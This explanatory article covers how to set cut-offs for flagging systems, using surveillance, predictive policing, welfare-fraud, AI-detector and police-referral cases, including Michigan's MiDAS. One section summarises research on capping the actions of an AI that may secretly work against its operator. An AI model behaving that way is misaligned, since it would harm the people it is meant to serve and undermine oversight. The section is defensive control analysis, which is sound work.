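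The calculation also assumes that each person's chance of being involved depends only on the person one step back. In a closed group, someone with links to four known members is much more likely to belong than someone with a link to one. If an operator can take a random sample of confirmed cases and investigate some of the people at each distance from them, it should measure how many are involved rather than rely on the calculation.

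### Three hops from a phone number

The US National Security Agency (NSA) made the best-documented attempt to follow links on a national scale. It collected the calling records of nearly every American and used them to look for unknown terrorists among the contacts of suspected ones. An analyst could start only from a "seed", a phone number that one of 22 officials had approved on reasonable suspicion of a link to a terrorist group. The analyst could then follow calls up to three hops from the seed, to its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts.

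The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), a US government watchdog, calculated that if each number had 75 new contacts, a search from one seed number would cover 5,625 numbers at the second hop and over 420,000 at the third. The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012, enough to reach more than 120 million numbers if none of the contacts overlapped.

The NSA needed suspicion only for the seed. Under a process that a court approved in 2012, its system could automatically copy everything within three hops of the seed into a separate store, which analysts could search without new suspicion. The court didn't require a record of those searches.

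Being in the store did not make someone a suspect. In the programme's first three years under court supervision, the NSA sent other agencies 277 reports naming about 2,900 numbers, a tiny fraction of those within reach. Even so, the board concluded that the programme had "shown only limited value" and recommended ending it. Until then, it wanted the NSA to stop at two hops and get a new approval for each number before going further from it.

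The NSA seems to have lost little by giving up the third hop. *What Does It Mean When the NSA Has Your Number?* (Breslow, 2014) reported that a presidential review had found the agency made a third hop in only "a very few instances". President Obama then limited searches to two hops.

Such a limit depends on where the counting starts. According to Techdirt's *NSA Appears To Be Chaining Calls Using Phone Numbers One Hop Out*, the blogger Marcy Wheeler noticed wording in court orders that let the NSA use numbers one hop from an approved seed as new starting points. If that reading is right, a two-hop search could reach people three hops from the original suspect.

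Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one in 2015. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that the NSA suspended the narrower programme in early 2019, after weighing its intelligence value against its costs and its problems with compliance and data quality.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2013 the Chicago police used links between people to predict who would be killed. A model counted how often each person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim (one hop), or with someone who had been arrested with such a victim (two hops). Police staff adjusted the results using police intelligence and produced a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND Corporation evaluation, covers what happened over the next year.

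| Group | People | Killed within a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Arrested before, linked to a victim, not listed | 17,754 | 64 | 0.4% |
| Arrested before, no such link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| No criminal record | almost 2 million | 85 | under 0.01% |

People with a link were about 12 times as likely to be killed as other people with an arrest record. But 338 of the 405 victims had no link in the police data, so this model could not have flagged them at any cut-off. The list of 426 people included only three of the 67 victims who had a link, and the other 423 people on it were not killed.

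People on the list were about 50 times as likely to be killed as the average city resident, though each person's risk was still below 1%. Saunders and colleagues put this ratio at 233, but that figure compares people on the list with residents who had no criminal record.

The list did better at predicting gun violence in general. Of the people on it, 6.8% were shot or arrested for a shooting within the year, compared with about 3% of linked people who were not on the list and 0.2% of people who had an arrest record but no link. If the police had used the list to offer help, the offers might have been worthwhile even if only one in fifteen was useful.

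District commanders received little guidance, and officers generally just made contact with the people listed. Those people were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people off the list, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The numbers are small (nine arrests, against five in the matched group), and the researchers found that extra contact with officers didn't explain the difference. The police said it may have arisen because they had looked through the list for suspects after shootings, although the model was built to predict victims.

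The model's developers later reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a newer version were involved in gun violence over 18 months. That figure covers a broader outcome and a longer period than the 0.7% for homicide, so the improvement is smaller than the two numbers suggest, but a model using links can predict violence better than the first version did.

### Suspicion through an agency or a neighbourhood

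People can be linked indirectly, for example through a business they use. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority suspected certain childminding agencies of organising fraud and treated parents who used them as suspects too. It stopped payments and demanded large sums back from many families who had done nothing wrong or had made small mistakes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

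The authority had some reason to suspect the agency's clients. Suppose an agency is committing fraud and 20 of its 200 client families are involved. Each family then has a 10% chance of being involved, ten times the base rate in the worked example, which is a good reason to read all 200 files. But stopping all 200 payments would punish 180 innocent families.

SyRI, another Dutch system, linked people by address. It combined government records, including those on work, debts, housing and benefits, to look for signs of fraud one neighbourhood at a time. Vervloesem (2020), in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, reports that agencies used it mainly in low-income neighbourhoods. Five municipalities asked for an analysis in its first five years, and two of the projects went ahead. A newspaper investigation in 2019 found that they had uncovered no new fraud.

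*Siri’s evil sister. When the Dutch public service steals your data* (2021), published by the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports another 22 projects that used SyRI or its precursors between 2008 and 2014. An earlier project had treated low water use as a sign that a claimant was secretly living with a partner elsewhere. Vervloesem points out that the claimant might also be frugal or have a broken meter.

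SyRI had some safeguards. The ministry checked the flagged people first and withheld the names of those it considered false positives, and an agency had to investigate each remaining case before imposing a penalty. A court in The Hague nevertheless stopped the system in February 2020 because it violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that the state should use new technology against fraud, but found this system too opaque and its protections too weak.

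Concentrating on places with more fraud can be sensible, because a higher base rate raises precision. But an agency that searches mainly in poor neighbourhoods will record most of its fraud there, wherever fraud is actually most common. It would need to check a sample of richer neighbourhoods before it could claim that evidence supported its choice.

### Lavender

In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about the army's conduct in Gaza. They said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. According to the report, the army knew that about 10% of the marks were wrong and that some of the people marked had only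 a loose connection to a militant group, or none.

The IDF disputed this in a statement to the Guardian, saying it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called the system "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said its directives required analysts to verify every target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

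*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the army's systems. The army and the officers flatly contradict each other about what the system does. Their accounts conflict less over human checking, since the army described its rules and the officers described what they said happened in practice.

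The role of links between people is also partly inferred. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a 2023 presentation in which an Israeli intelligence official described software that learns from suspected members of a militant group and then looks for similar people in the rest of the population. The organization believes the software was Lavender or something built on the same technology. A book by the commander of the official's unit suggests possible grounds for suspicion, including sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses.

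Those signs would be much weaker in a war. On 13 October 2023 the army ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, so many innocent people changed address at once. A sign that fits nearly everyone has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however informative it was in peacetime.

Ynetnews reported that the 10% error figure came from a random sample, which is the right way to check, but the intelligence unit did the checking itself and used its own definition of a militant. An error rate of 10% across 37,000 marks would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The error rate would be higher if officers loosened the cut-off after the check, and one officer described constant pressure to provide more targets. A precision of 90% would be very good for choosing which benefit claims to read, but here a wrong mark could kill someone and the family at home with them.

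### What each limit costs

An operator can limit the spread of suspicion in several ways, but all of them miss some real cases. The table compares four rules, starting from one confirmed target in the network with 5% clustering, where each person has 40 contacts. "Model" means the fraud model from the worked example, which flags 80% of targets and 5% of innocent people.

| Rule | People flagged | Targets among them | Precision |
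|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone within two hops | 1,640 | 20.6 | 1.3% |
| Stop after one hop | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Take the second hop only from confirmed targets | 120 | 6 | 5% |
| Stop after one hop and require a flag from the model | 3.5 | 1.6 | 46% |

Stopping after one hop gives up 18.6 targets, only slightly more than the 16 one would find by picking 1,600 people at random. The loss is more serious for a well-run ring whose organisers stay two or three steps away from the people who submit the claims.

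Taking the second hop only from confirmed targets partly solves that problem. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board proposed a similar rule for the NSA, but asked only for reasonable suspicion at each new starting point. In the example, the operator investigates the 40 contacts, finds two targets and follows their 80 contacts, who include four more. It ignores the 1,520 people reached through innocent contacts. About 15 of them are targets, but that rate, 0.96%, is slightly lower than in the general population, so the operator would do better to pick people at random. The rule finds a ring one layer at a time and misses part of it if an innocent person is the only link to that part.

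Instead of stopping at a fixed distance, an operator can let the score decay with each hop. Decay misses fewer cases than a hard stop, because a distant link can still be enough to flag someone who already looks suspicious. But the decay has to be fast enough. Halving the extra suspicion at each hop is about right only when half of a target's contacts are targets. If 5% are, and the base rate is 1%, halving after the first hop would put people three hops away at 2%, when their true chance is 1.01%.

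Hubs, such as landlords and clinics linked to many people, need their own rule. If 300 tenants share a landlord, one dishonest tenant can put the other 299 under suspicion, and suspicion can spread through a busy clinic to thousands of patients. The NSA's technical staff could remove "high volume" phone numbers from the records for a similar reason. Ignoring hubs altogether would protect a landlord or clinic that organises fraud, so it is better to keep investigating the hub but stop suspicion from passing through it. The Dutch parents' experience suggests that even proof against a hub should lead only to a check of its clients' files.

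Requiring independent evidence improves precision the most. A direct link to a confirmed target has a likelihood ratio of 5.2, and a flag from the model has a ratio of 16. If the two are independent, their ratios multiply, and the chance of fraud rises to 46%, compared with 5% for the link alone and 13.9% for the flag alone. At two hops the link's ratio is only 1.16, which raises a flagged claim's chance of fraud from 13.9% to 15.8%. In the table, the requirement misses 0.4 of the two targets one hop away. The actual loss could be much higher, because a competent ring makes each file look clean, and the links may be the only evidence against it.

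The evidence also has to be independent. In Chicago, two people arrested together each gained an arrest record and a link to the other from the same event. A system that treated the record and the link as separate reasons for suspicion would count one arrest twice.

Finally, an operator can refuse to spread suspicion from unconfirmed flags. Only 13.9% of the flagged claims in the worked example are fraudulent, so a contact of a flagged claimant has about a 1.5% chance of being a target, not 5%. The 5,750 flagged claims would also have 230,000 contacts in total, more than twice the number of claims in the population. Two flagged people who know each other can raise each other's scores, and unconfirmed flags do further damage if they later become training data.

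This rule delays action against the rest of a fraud ring. If it takes six months to confirm one fraud, the other members have six months to collect their money and disappear. In the meantime, an investigator could still check the links of a serious case by hand. If the ring uses a single bank account, the operator could also hold new payments into that account, which would affect only the people who use it.

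## Setting the cut-off and limiting the number of flags

Someone has to decide how high a score must be before the system flags a case. An operator can set this cut-off by comparing the harm from wrong flags with the harm from missed cases, by counting how many cases its staff can check, or by limiting the share of flags that are wrong. The table adds two stricter cut-offs to the worked example. The strictest flags 40% of fraudulent claims and 0.3% of honest ones, and the next strictest flags 60% and 1%.

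| Cut-off | Flags | Frauds found | Precision | Precision of marginal flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 697 | 400 | 57.4% | – |
| Stricter | 1,590 | 600 | 37.7% | 22.4% |
| Original | 5,750 | 800 | 13.9% | 4.8% |
| Looser | 10,800 | 900 | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| Looser still | 20,750 | 950 | 4.6% | 0.5% |

### Weighing a miss against a false flag

Suppose each fraud caught saves £960 after the cost of checking it, and each false flag costs £40 in staff time and delay to the claimant. By the cost rule given earlier, a flag is worth raising if the chance of fraud is above 40 / (960 + 40), or 4%. Of the marginal flags, 4.8% are fraudulent at the original cut-off and 2% at the looser one, so on average only those at the original cut-off are worth raising.

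Net benefit puts the same comparison into one number:

net benefit = frauds found − false flags × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the lowest chance of fraud at which the operator wants a flag. At 4%, the fraction is 1/24, so 24 false flags cancel out one fraud caught. The original cut-off has a net benefit of 800 − 4,950/24, or 594. It is worth as much as a system that caught 594 frauds and never flagged an honest claimant. The stricter cut-off scores 559 and the looser one 488, while flagging everyone scores −3,125. (Medical statisticians, who use net benefit to judge diagnostic tests, usually divide it by the number of people tested.)

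A simpler measure is the number needed to investigate, which is how many flags staff must check to find one target, or 1 divided by precision. On average, it is about 7 at the original cut-off and 12 at the looser one. But each extra fraud found by loosening the cut-off takes about 50 investigations, and at the assumed costs, finding one is worth at most 25 investigations.

The weak point of this method is the £40 estimate for the cost of a false flag. An operator can easily price ten minutes of a caseworker's time, but not a family's missed rent. If the average false flag costs £240, the threshold rises to 20%, the stricter cut-off becomes the best of the five, and the original cut-off does more harm than good. An operator should therefore repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest costs it finds plausible. The method suits an operator that can roughly estimate the cost of both kinds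 of error, can hire enough reviewers, and has scores that match the true chance of fraud near the cut-off.

### Filling the reviewers' time

Many operators set the number of flags by how many claims their staff can check. If caseworkers can check 1,600 claims, the system sends them the 1,600 with the highest scores. This is roughly the same as using the stricter cut-off, and it finds 600 frauds. The rule works even if the scores are badly calibrated, as long as they rank claims sensibly. It suits systems in which a flag has no effect on the claimant until a person has reviewed it.

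The operator can also work out what more staff would achieve. Moving from the stricter cut-off to the original one takes 4,160 more checks and finds 200 more frauds. At the first set of costs, the gain is £33,600, or about £8 per check, which is a fairly weak case for hiring.

Treating review capacity as a quota is risky. An operator with enough staff for 10,800 checks could keep them busy by using the looser cut-off, but it would be £102,000 worse off than with the original one. A quota also doesn't adjust to the amount of fraud. If fraud stopped completely, a system set to send 1,600 claims for review would send 1,600 honest ones. It is safer to treat capacity as a maximum and also require a minimum score, so that reviewers sometimes run out of cases.

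### A ceiling on wrong flags

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that fall on non-targets. Limiting it makes most sense when the flag itself does harm, for instance when the system freezes a payment before anyone reads the file. If the operator allows at most half the flags to be wrong, only the strictest cut-off in the table qualifies, with 43% of flags wrong, compared with 62% at the next strictest.

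The operator doesn't know which flags are wrong, so it has to estimate what share are. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, compares the number of flags raised with the number expected if every claim were honest. The operator takes a sample of claims it knows are honest and measures what share score above a possible cut-off. At the strictest cut-off, 0.3% do. If all 100,000 claims were honest, the system would raise about 300 flags. It raises 697, so about 43% of them could be false. The operator then loosens the cut-off until this estimate reaches the ceiling.

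This method doesn't need the base rate, which helps when nobody knows how much fraud there is, but it needs many honest claims. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about three above the strictest cut-off, too few for a reliable estimate. The sample must also resemble the people screened, because a rate measured in a lightly policed area would be far too low for a heavily policed one.

A ceiling also limits only the average across all flags. Starting from the 697 flags, the operator could add about 187 claimants from the next band of scores, only 42 of them fraudulent, and half of all its flags would still be correct. If a frozen payment is justified only when fraud is more likely than not, most of those 187 claimants would be treated unfairly. An operator that must justify each flag separately also needs a minimum probability of fraud for each case.

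### Recall depends on the budget

In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) measured how much recall increases with a larger review budget. They simulated AI agents that buy online services for their users, and added twenty kinds of fraud and other misconduct. They then tuned the same detectors to several budgets, each a limit on the share of honest sessions that the detectors could flag. A session is a series of actions by one agent.

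The last column of the table is a calculation for a population in which 1% of sessions are fraudulent and the detectors use their whole budget.

| Review budget | Recall | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 20.8% |
| 5% | 44% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 44% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 69% | 3.4% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise these detectors as catching 69% of fraud or 26%, depending on the review budget. Srivastava and Paul conclude that recall, the share of fraud caught, is "a function of the budget rather than a property of the detector". A buyer should ask for recall at the number of cases it can review.

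Doubling the budget from 5% to 10% did not increase recall. The risk scores come in steps, so a small change in the budget may not change which sessions the detectors flag. The steps also make strict limits hard to meet. The researchers set a separate limit of 1% on honest sessions blocked outright, but two of three runs exceeded it, at 1.5% and 1.9%. Many honest sessions shared the highest score, so the only cut-off that stayed below the limit would have blocked nothing.

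A budget should also cover the whole system. Seven detectors with a 10% budget each would together send 47% of sessions for review, according to Srivastava and Paul. An agency could easily overlook this if separate teams ran its checks on identity, income and housing, and each thought its own error rate was modest.

Even a generous budget leaves some kinds of fraud almost entirely undetected. With a 10% budget, the detectors did no better than chance on eight of the twenty kinds of fraud, and they caught only 3% of sessions in which a seller charged more than the quoted price. These sellers added 15–70%, but 14.6% of honest purchases also cost over 15% more than quoted. To catch more overcharging, the system would have had to refuse about a fifth of legitimate purchases.

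Checking every flag can also cost more than the fraud. The median payment was 0.7 cents, and the researchers assumed that a human review costs a dollar. Running the detectors on the test traffic cost $138, including $123 for reviews, and protected $18 of payments. The system would break even at a median payment of about five cents. Even at ten cents a review, it cost more than the payments were worth. For tiny payments, the researchers suggest having a person review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, instead of reviewing each payment.

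The traffic was synthetic, though based on figures from real payments, and both researchers work for Gordon AI, which built the detectors. Other systems will have different numbers, but any operator can make a similar table by testing several budgets on its own cases.

### When no cut-off is good enough

Some scores can't separate the people an operator wants to catch from the people it wants to leave alone. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors of AI-written text on 642 published abstracts. They also had a language model produce three new versions of each abstract: an edit, an edit that also drew on the full article, and a new abstract written from the article alone. The table gives the results for abstracts from 2023–25.

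| Detector and cut-off | Originals flagged | Edited abstracts flagged | AI versions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, 0.4 | 15.8% | 85.1% | 10.5% |
| Pangram, 0.5 | 14.9% | 80.1% | 13.5% |
| Pangram, 0.6 | 14.9% | 79.8% | 13.8% |
| GPTZero, 0.4 | 10.1% | 49.4% | 37.6% |
| GPTZero, 0.5 | 8.9% | 48.5% | 38.4% |
| GPTZero, 0.6 | 8.6% | 48.2% | 38.6% |

Moving the cut-off changes very little. Suppose a university allows students to polish their own writing with AI but forbids them to submit text that AI wrote. At a cut-off of 0.5, Pangram flagged 97.3% of the abstracts AI had written from scratch and 80.1% of those it had only edited, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. GPTZero's ratio was about 1.8. A flag would give the university almost no evidence of which a student had done.

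The detectors did much better at telling AI-edited abstracts from ones written without AI. Neither flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013–15, before tools like ChatGPT existed, while Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions. So some of the flagged originals from 2023–25 may have involved AI. If the university banned all AI rewriting, a flag from Pangram could be strong evidence of a violation. The test may also be harsh on the detectors, because the editing instruction was to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar.

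Karr and colleagues ran the texts through a "humanizer", software that rewrites text so that detectors miss it. Both detectors then missed more than 96% of the AI versions at a cut-off of 0.5. Pangram's average scores for recent abstracts fell to 0.03–0.04, so a university would have to lower the cut-off almost to zero to catch most of them. A student who used AI only to polish an essay could be more likely to be flagged than one who had AI write it and then ran it through a humanizer, even though evading detection is harder to excuse.

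An operator in this position needs a better score. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports an example. OpenAI estimated that its new detector of child sexual abuse images would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool and find about as many abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse. A stricter cut-off on the old tool could not be expected to do this, because it would normally miss some real cases.

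### When OpenAI calls the police

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, but the cut-off for telling the police failed.

On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old account holder killed two family members at home, then five children and a teacher at a local secondary school. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The family of a girl who was seriously injured has sued the company for negligence.

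O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government, dated 26 February, suggests that OpenAI had started to change its criteria before the attack. It dates the company's work with outside experts to "several months ago". It doesn't mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. Whenever an operator lowers a threshold, it should review recent cases that fell just short of the old one.

The case for a lower bar is strong. People who plan an attack may never type out the target, the means and the timing, so a rule that requires all three will miss some of them. The police may also know things OpenAI doesn't, and they can visit someone, which its reviewers can't. A ban alone may achieve little, since the attacker had a second account.

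Many people write about violence without intending any, which is a reason for caution. OpenAI notes in its policy that users discuss violence in fictional, historical and political contexts, and that automated systems can miss intent and nuance. A company can't take back a report to the police, though it can reverse a mistaken ban within days.

The case of the Brazilian farmer mentioned earlier shows how serious the consequences of a referral can be. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. According to Rijo, the man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversation, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but an innocent man lost nearly two months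 of freedom if it is false. Investigators should get the whole conversation whether or not the accusation is true.

OpenAI has published too little to show whether its new threshold for law enforcement referrals is set correctly. It reported over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but not their outcomes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company also did not say how many accounts it banned or paused, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of bans led to a referral. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 but does not give the number of referrals for violence.

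The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country. The most useful figure would be the share of marginal referrals (those allowed only under the looser criteria) that the police thought worth pursuing.

OpenAI is also adding milder responses. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone fixates on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats. When someone tries to find child abuse material, OpenAI shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. Each response can have its own cut-off. Wrongly ending a chat is an annoyance, so its cut-off can be much lower than the one for calling the police.

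### An illustration with a billion users

In this invented example, a service has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack. Its system catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 other users.

| | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 10,000 | 10,900 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 999,989,000 | 999,989,100 |

Precision is 8%, so eleven out of every twelve flags are wrong, even though the likelihood ratio is 90,000, hundreds of times higher than at the strictest cut-off in the worked example. Precision also depends heavily on the number of planners, which nobody knows. It would be 0.9% with 100 planners and 47% with 10,000.

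Suppose the company then lowers the cut-off, which raises recall to 95% and doubles the false flags. It catches 50 more planners and flags 10,000 more innocent people, or 200 for each additional planner. If the flags go straight to the police, the change is worthwhile only if stopping one planner justifies 200 mistaken reports. Many people would accept that if each planner were certain to kill and a mistaken report meant a short, polite visit. They might not if most planners would never act, or if the police arrived with guns drawn. Human reviewers can remove some false flags before anyone calls the police, but they would have to clear more than 90% of the innocent people for even half the referrals to be correct.

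### Limiting an AI whose aims are unknown

So far, we have assumed that the operator knows roughly how good its model is. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, ask what to do when the AI may be working against its operator. Their analysis is about any action that helps some people and harms others, such as a medical treatment, but it also applies to flags.

The operator gains one point for acting on the right person, loses one for acting on the wrong person, and scores zero for leaving someone alone. It knows how common targets are in each group, but only the AI can tell who they are. An aligned AI uses that knowledge to maximize the operator's score, and a misaligned one uses it to minimize the score. The operator can't verify individual choices, but it can count them, so it fixes the number of people the AI acts on in each group.

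In the worked example, with 1,000 fraudulent claims and 99,000 honest ones, the best and worst outcomes would be:

| Limit on flags | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1,000 | −99,000 |
| 1,000 | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| 500 | +500 | −500 |
| 100 | +100 | −100 |

Limiting the AI to 1,000 flags cuts the possible damage by 99% and loses no benefit, because a perfect, aligned AI would flag only the 1,000 frauds anyway. Below 1,000, each point of protection gained is a point of benefit lost. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this one-for-one trade-off holds whenever the AI has unrestricted information. A tighter limit makes the operator rely less on the AI, but it doesn't improve the trade-off. If hits and false flags have different values, the ratio is no longer one-for-one, but it is still the same at every limit below 1,000.

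The model fixes the number of actions, but in practice it is better here to set only a maximum. If 1,000 claimants were dishonest, even a perfect AI required to raise exactly 2,000 flags would have to flag 1,000 honest claimants. With a cap of 2,000, it could stop after flagging the 1,000 dishonest ones.

A cap costs the operator more when the AI has the right goal but makes mistakes. With a cap of 1,000 flags, the fraud model in the worked example would find about 470 frauds, compared with 800 at the original cut-off. Using the example's first set of costs, the operator would lose about £140,000 of net savings. The cap protects against a model that might be much worse than it looked in testing, so an operator with good evidence about its model could reasonably choose a higher one.

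Fudenberg and Liang find that limiting what the AI can learn about people can improve the trade-off between the possible gain from an aligned AI and the possible loss from a misaligned one. In one example, the action would help 400 of 900 people. The operator lets the AI act on 150 of them and gives it only information that never puts anyone's chance of benefiting below one in three. An aligned AI can still gain 150 points, but a misaligned one can lose only 50, because at least 50 of the people it picks will benefit. Fudenberg and Liang treat these limits as abstract quantities, and an operator might struggle to find real data with the right properties.

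This protection nearly disappears for rare targets. The guaranteed minimum can't be higher than the base rate, so at 1% the operator could ensure only that a misaligned AI did no worse than random selection. Under the model, the case for relying on AI is therefore stronger in groups where the base rate is close to the break-even chance. If a false flag does as much harm as a catch does good, that chance is 50%, far above a 1% base rate. If a false flag does only a twenty-fourth as much harm as a catch does good, the break-even chance is 4%, and using the AI is easier to justify. The benefits agency fits this second case if its flags lead only to a quick look at a file. A company that reports users to the police is probably closer to the first case.

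A real over-flagging model is rarely as adversarial as the one in this theory. If its training rewarded recall, it may rank cases fairly well but flag too far down the list, so a cap removes its worst flags first. If the ranking is bad, a cap only limits how many people the model harms. Separate caps for each district or age group would also prevent a faulty model's flags from all falling on one of them.

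The main practical risk of a fixed cap is that it would hold back good flags if real cases suddenly rose. Before raising the cap, the operator can investigate a sample of the cases that just missed being flagged. A higher cap is justified if the share of targets in that sample exceeds the break-even chance.

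## Organising human review of flags

Operators often defend a low-precision system by promising that a person will check every flag. This check removes false flags only if reviewers dismiss flags on honest cases much more often than flags on guilty ones. In the worked example, reviewers receive 800 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones at the original cut-off. The table gives invented results for four kinds of reviewer.

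| Reviewer | Frauds confirmed | Honest claims confirmed as fraud | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 720 | 495 | 59% |
| Trusts the flags | 784 | 2,970 | 21% |
| Expects false alarms | 400 | 99 | 80% |
| Has widened the idea of fraud | 760 | 1,485 | 34% |

The reviewer who expects false alarms has the highest precision but lets through half of the fraud the model found. An operator that judged reviewers only by how many of their decisions were upheld on appeal would probably rate this reviewer highest.

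### Trusting the machine

A flag is evidence, so a reviewer should give it some weight, but it is a mistake to treat a 13.9% chance of fraud as near certainty. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that fraud examiners over-rely on risk scores and look for familiar patterns because that is how people make decisions under pressure. Ugale, who runs a US non-profit on public spending, wants agencies to audit how staff use a tool as well as its accuracy.

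Some of the largest real-world evidence comes from Michigan, where a computer decided some fraud cases alone and passed others to investigators.

### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to detect fraudulent benefit claims. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that the system cost $47 million and that the agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. By August 2015, MiDAS had accused over 40,000 people of fraud without any human involvement.

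MiDAS searched for discrepancies going back six years. It took the wages employers had reported for each quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. MiDAS would average the $6,000 over 13 weeks and find about $460 of undeclared income in each week of unemployment, although the claimant had honestly reported none.

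The system then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many of these people no longer claimed benefits and had no reason to log in, and the agency didn't email, write or call to tell them about it. If someone failed to reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS automatically recorded fraud. The agency often sent its demand for money to the wrong address or didn't send it at all, so most people learned of the finding after the 30 days for an appeal had passed. The agency left more than 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered.

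The state demanded the benefits back, with penalties of up to 400%. Many people faced penalties of $10,000 to $50,000, and some faced more than $187,000. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds. Some people lost their homes, struggled to find work with a fraud finding on their record, or attempted suicide. Gilman gives two figures for bankruptcies, more than 1,000 and over 11,000. MiDAS would have seemed a great success to anyone who looked only at the totals, because suspected fraud rose fivefold in a year and the penalties the state collected rose from $3 million a year to $69 million.

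A 2016 audit reviewed more than 22,000 of the accusations and found that 93% of those were wrong. Gilman attributes the audit to the agency, but a court opinion quoted in the same article attributes it to the state's Auditor General.

### What the investigators missed

The state then reviewed every case from those two years in which someone had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. The results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

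| Who made the original decision | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The rate was much lower where an investigator had been involved, which suggests that human review helped, but almost 10,000 of those findings were also reversed. The cases that went to investigators may also have been different from the start, which could explain some of the gap. The comparison leaves out any flags that investigators dismissed, because the review behind these figures covered only people with a penalty.

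The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), suggests that deference to the computer was only part of the problem. By May 2017 the agency had checked 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. Of those reversals, 72% concerned wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter. An investigator who accepted averaging as valid evidence would have confirmed these cases even without trusting the computer. In another 15% of reversals, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information, which suggests that a phone call could have prevented many of the mistakes.

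A fraud finding can be reversed even when the claimant was overpaid. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency reported that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The agency also reversed averaging cases when employers didn't supply weekly wages, which often happened. So MiDAS may have been better at finding overpayments than the 93% figure suggests. It still had no basis for calling them fraud, because it didn't check whether mistakes were deliberate.

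### What Michigan changed

The agency stopped making fraud decisions automatically in August 2015, under pressure from the federal government, a class action and the press. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a law signed in January 2017 barred fraud rulings unless a state worker verified them. The state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

Requiring a person to sign off would not have prevented the averaging errors, since investigators made them too. A second law, the Michigan Legislature's *2017 PA 0226* (2017), addressed the cause by requiring the agency to have weekly wage information from the employer before it can treat unreported earnings as fraud. Other changes cut the penalty from 200% to 100% for a first offence and from 400% to 150% for later ones, according to *Governor Rick Snyder approves unemployment reforms after false fraud fiasco*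 (Guyette and Jackman, 2017).

Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff in a class action, received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014. He appealed on time, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June. In September it accepted that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that claimants could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. Two of the three dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an existing test for such claims and refused damages in this case.

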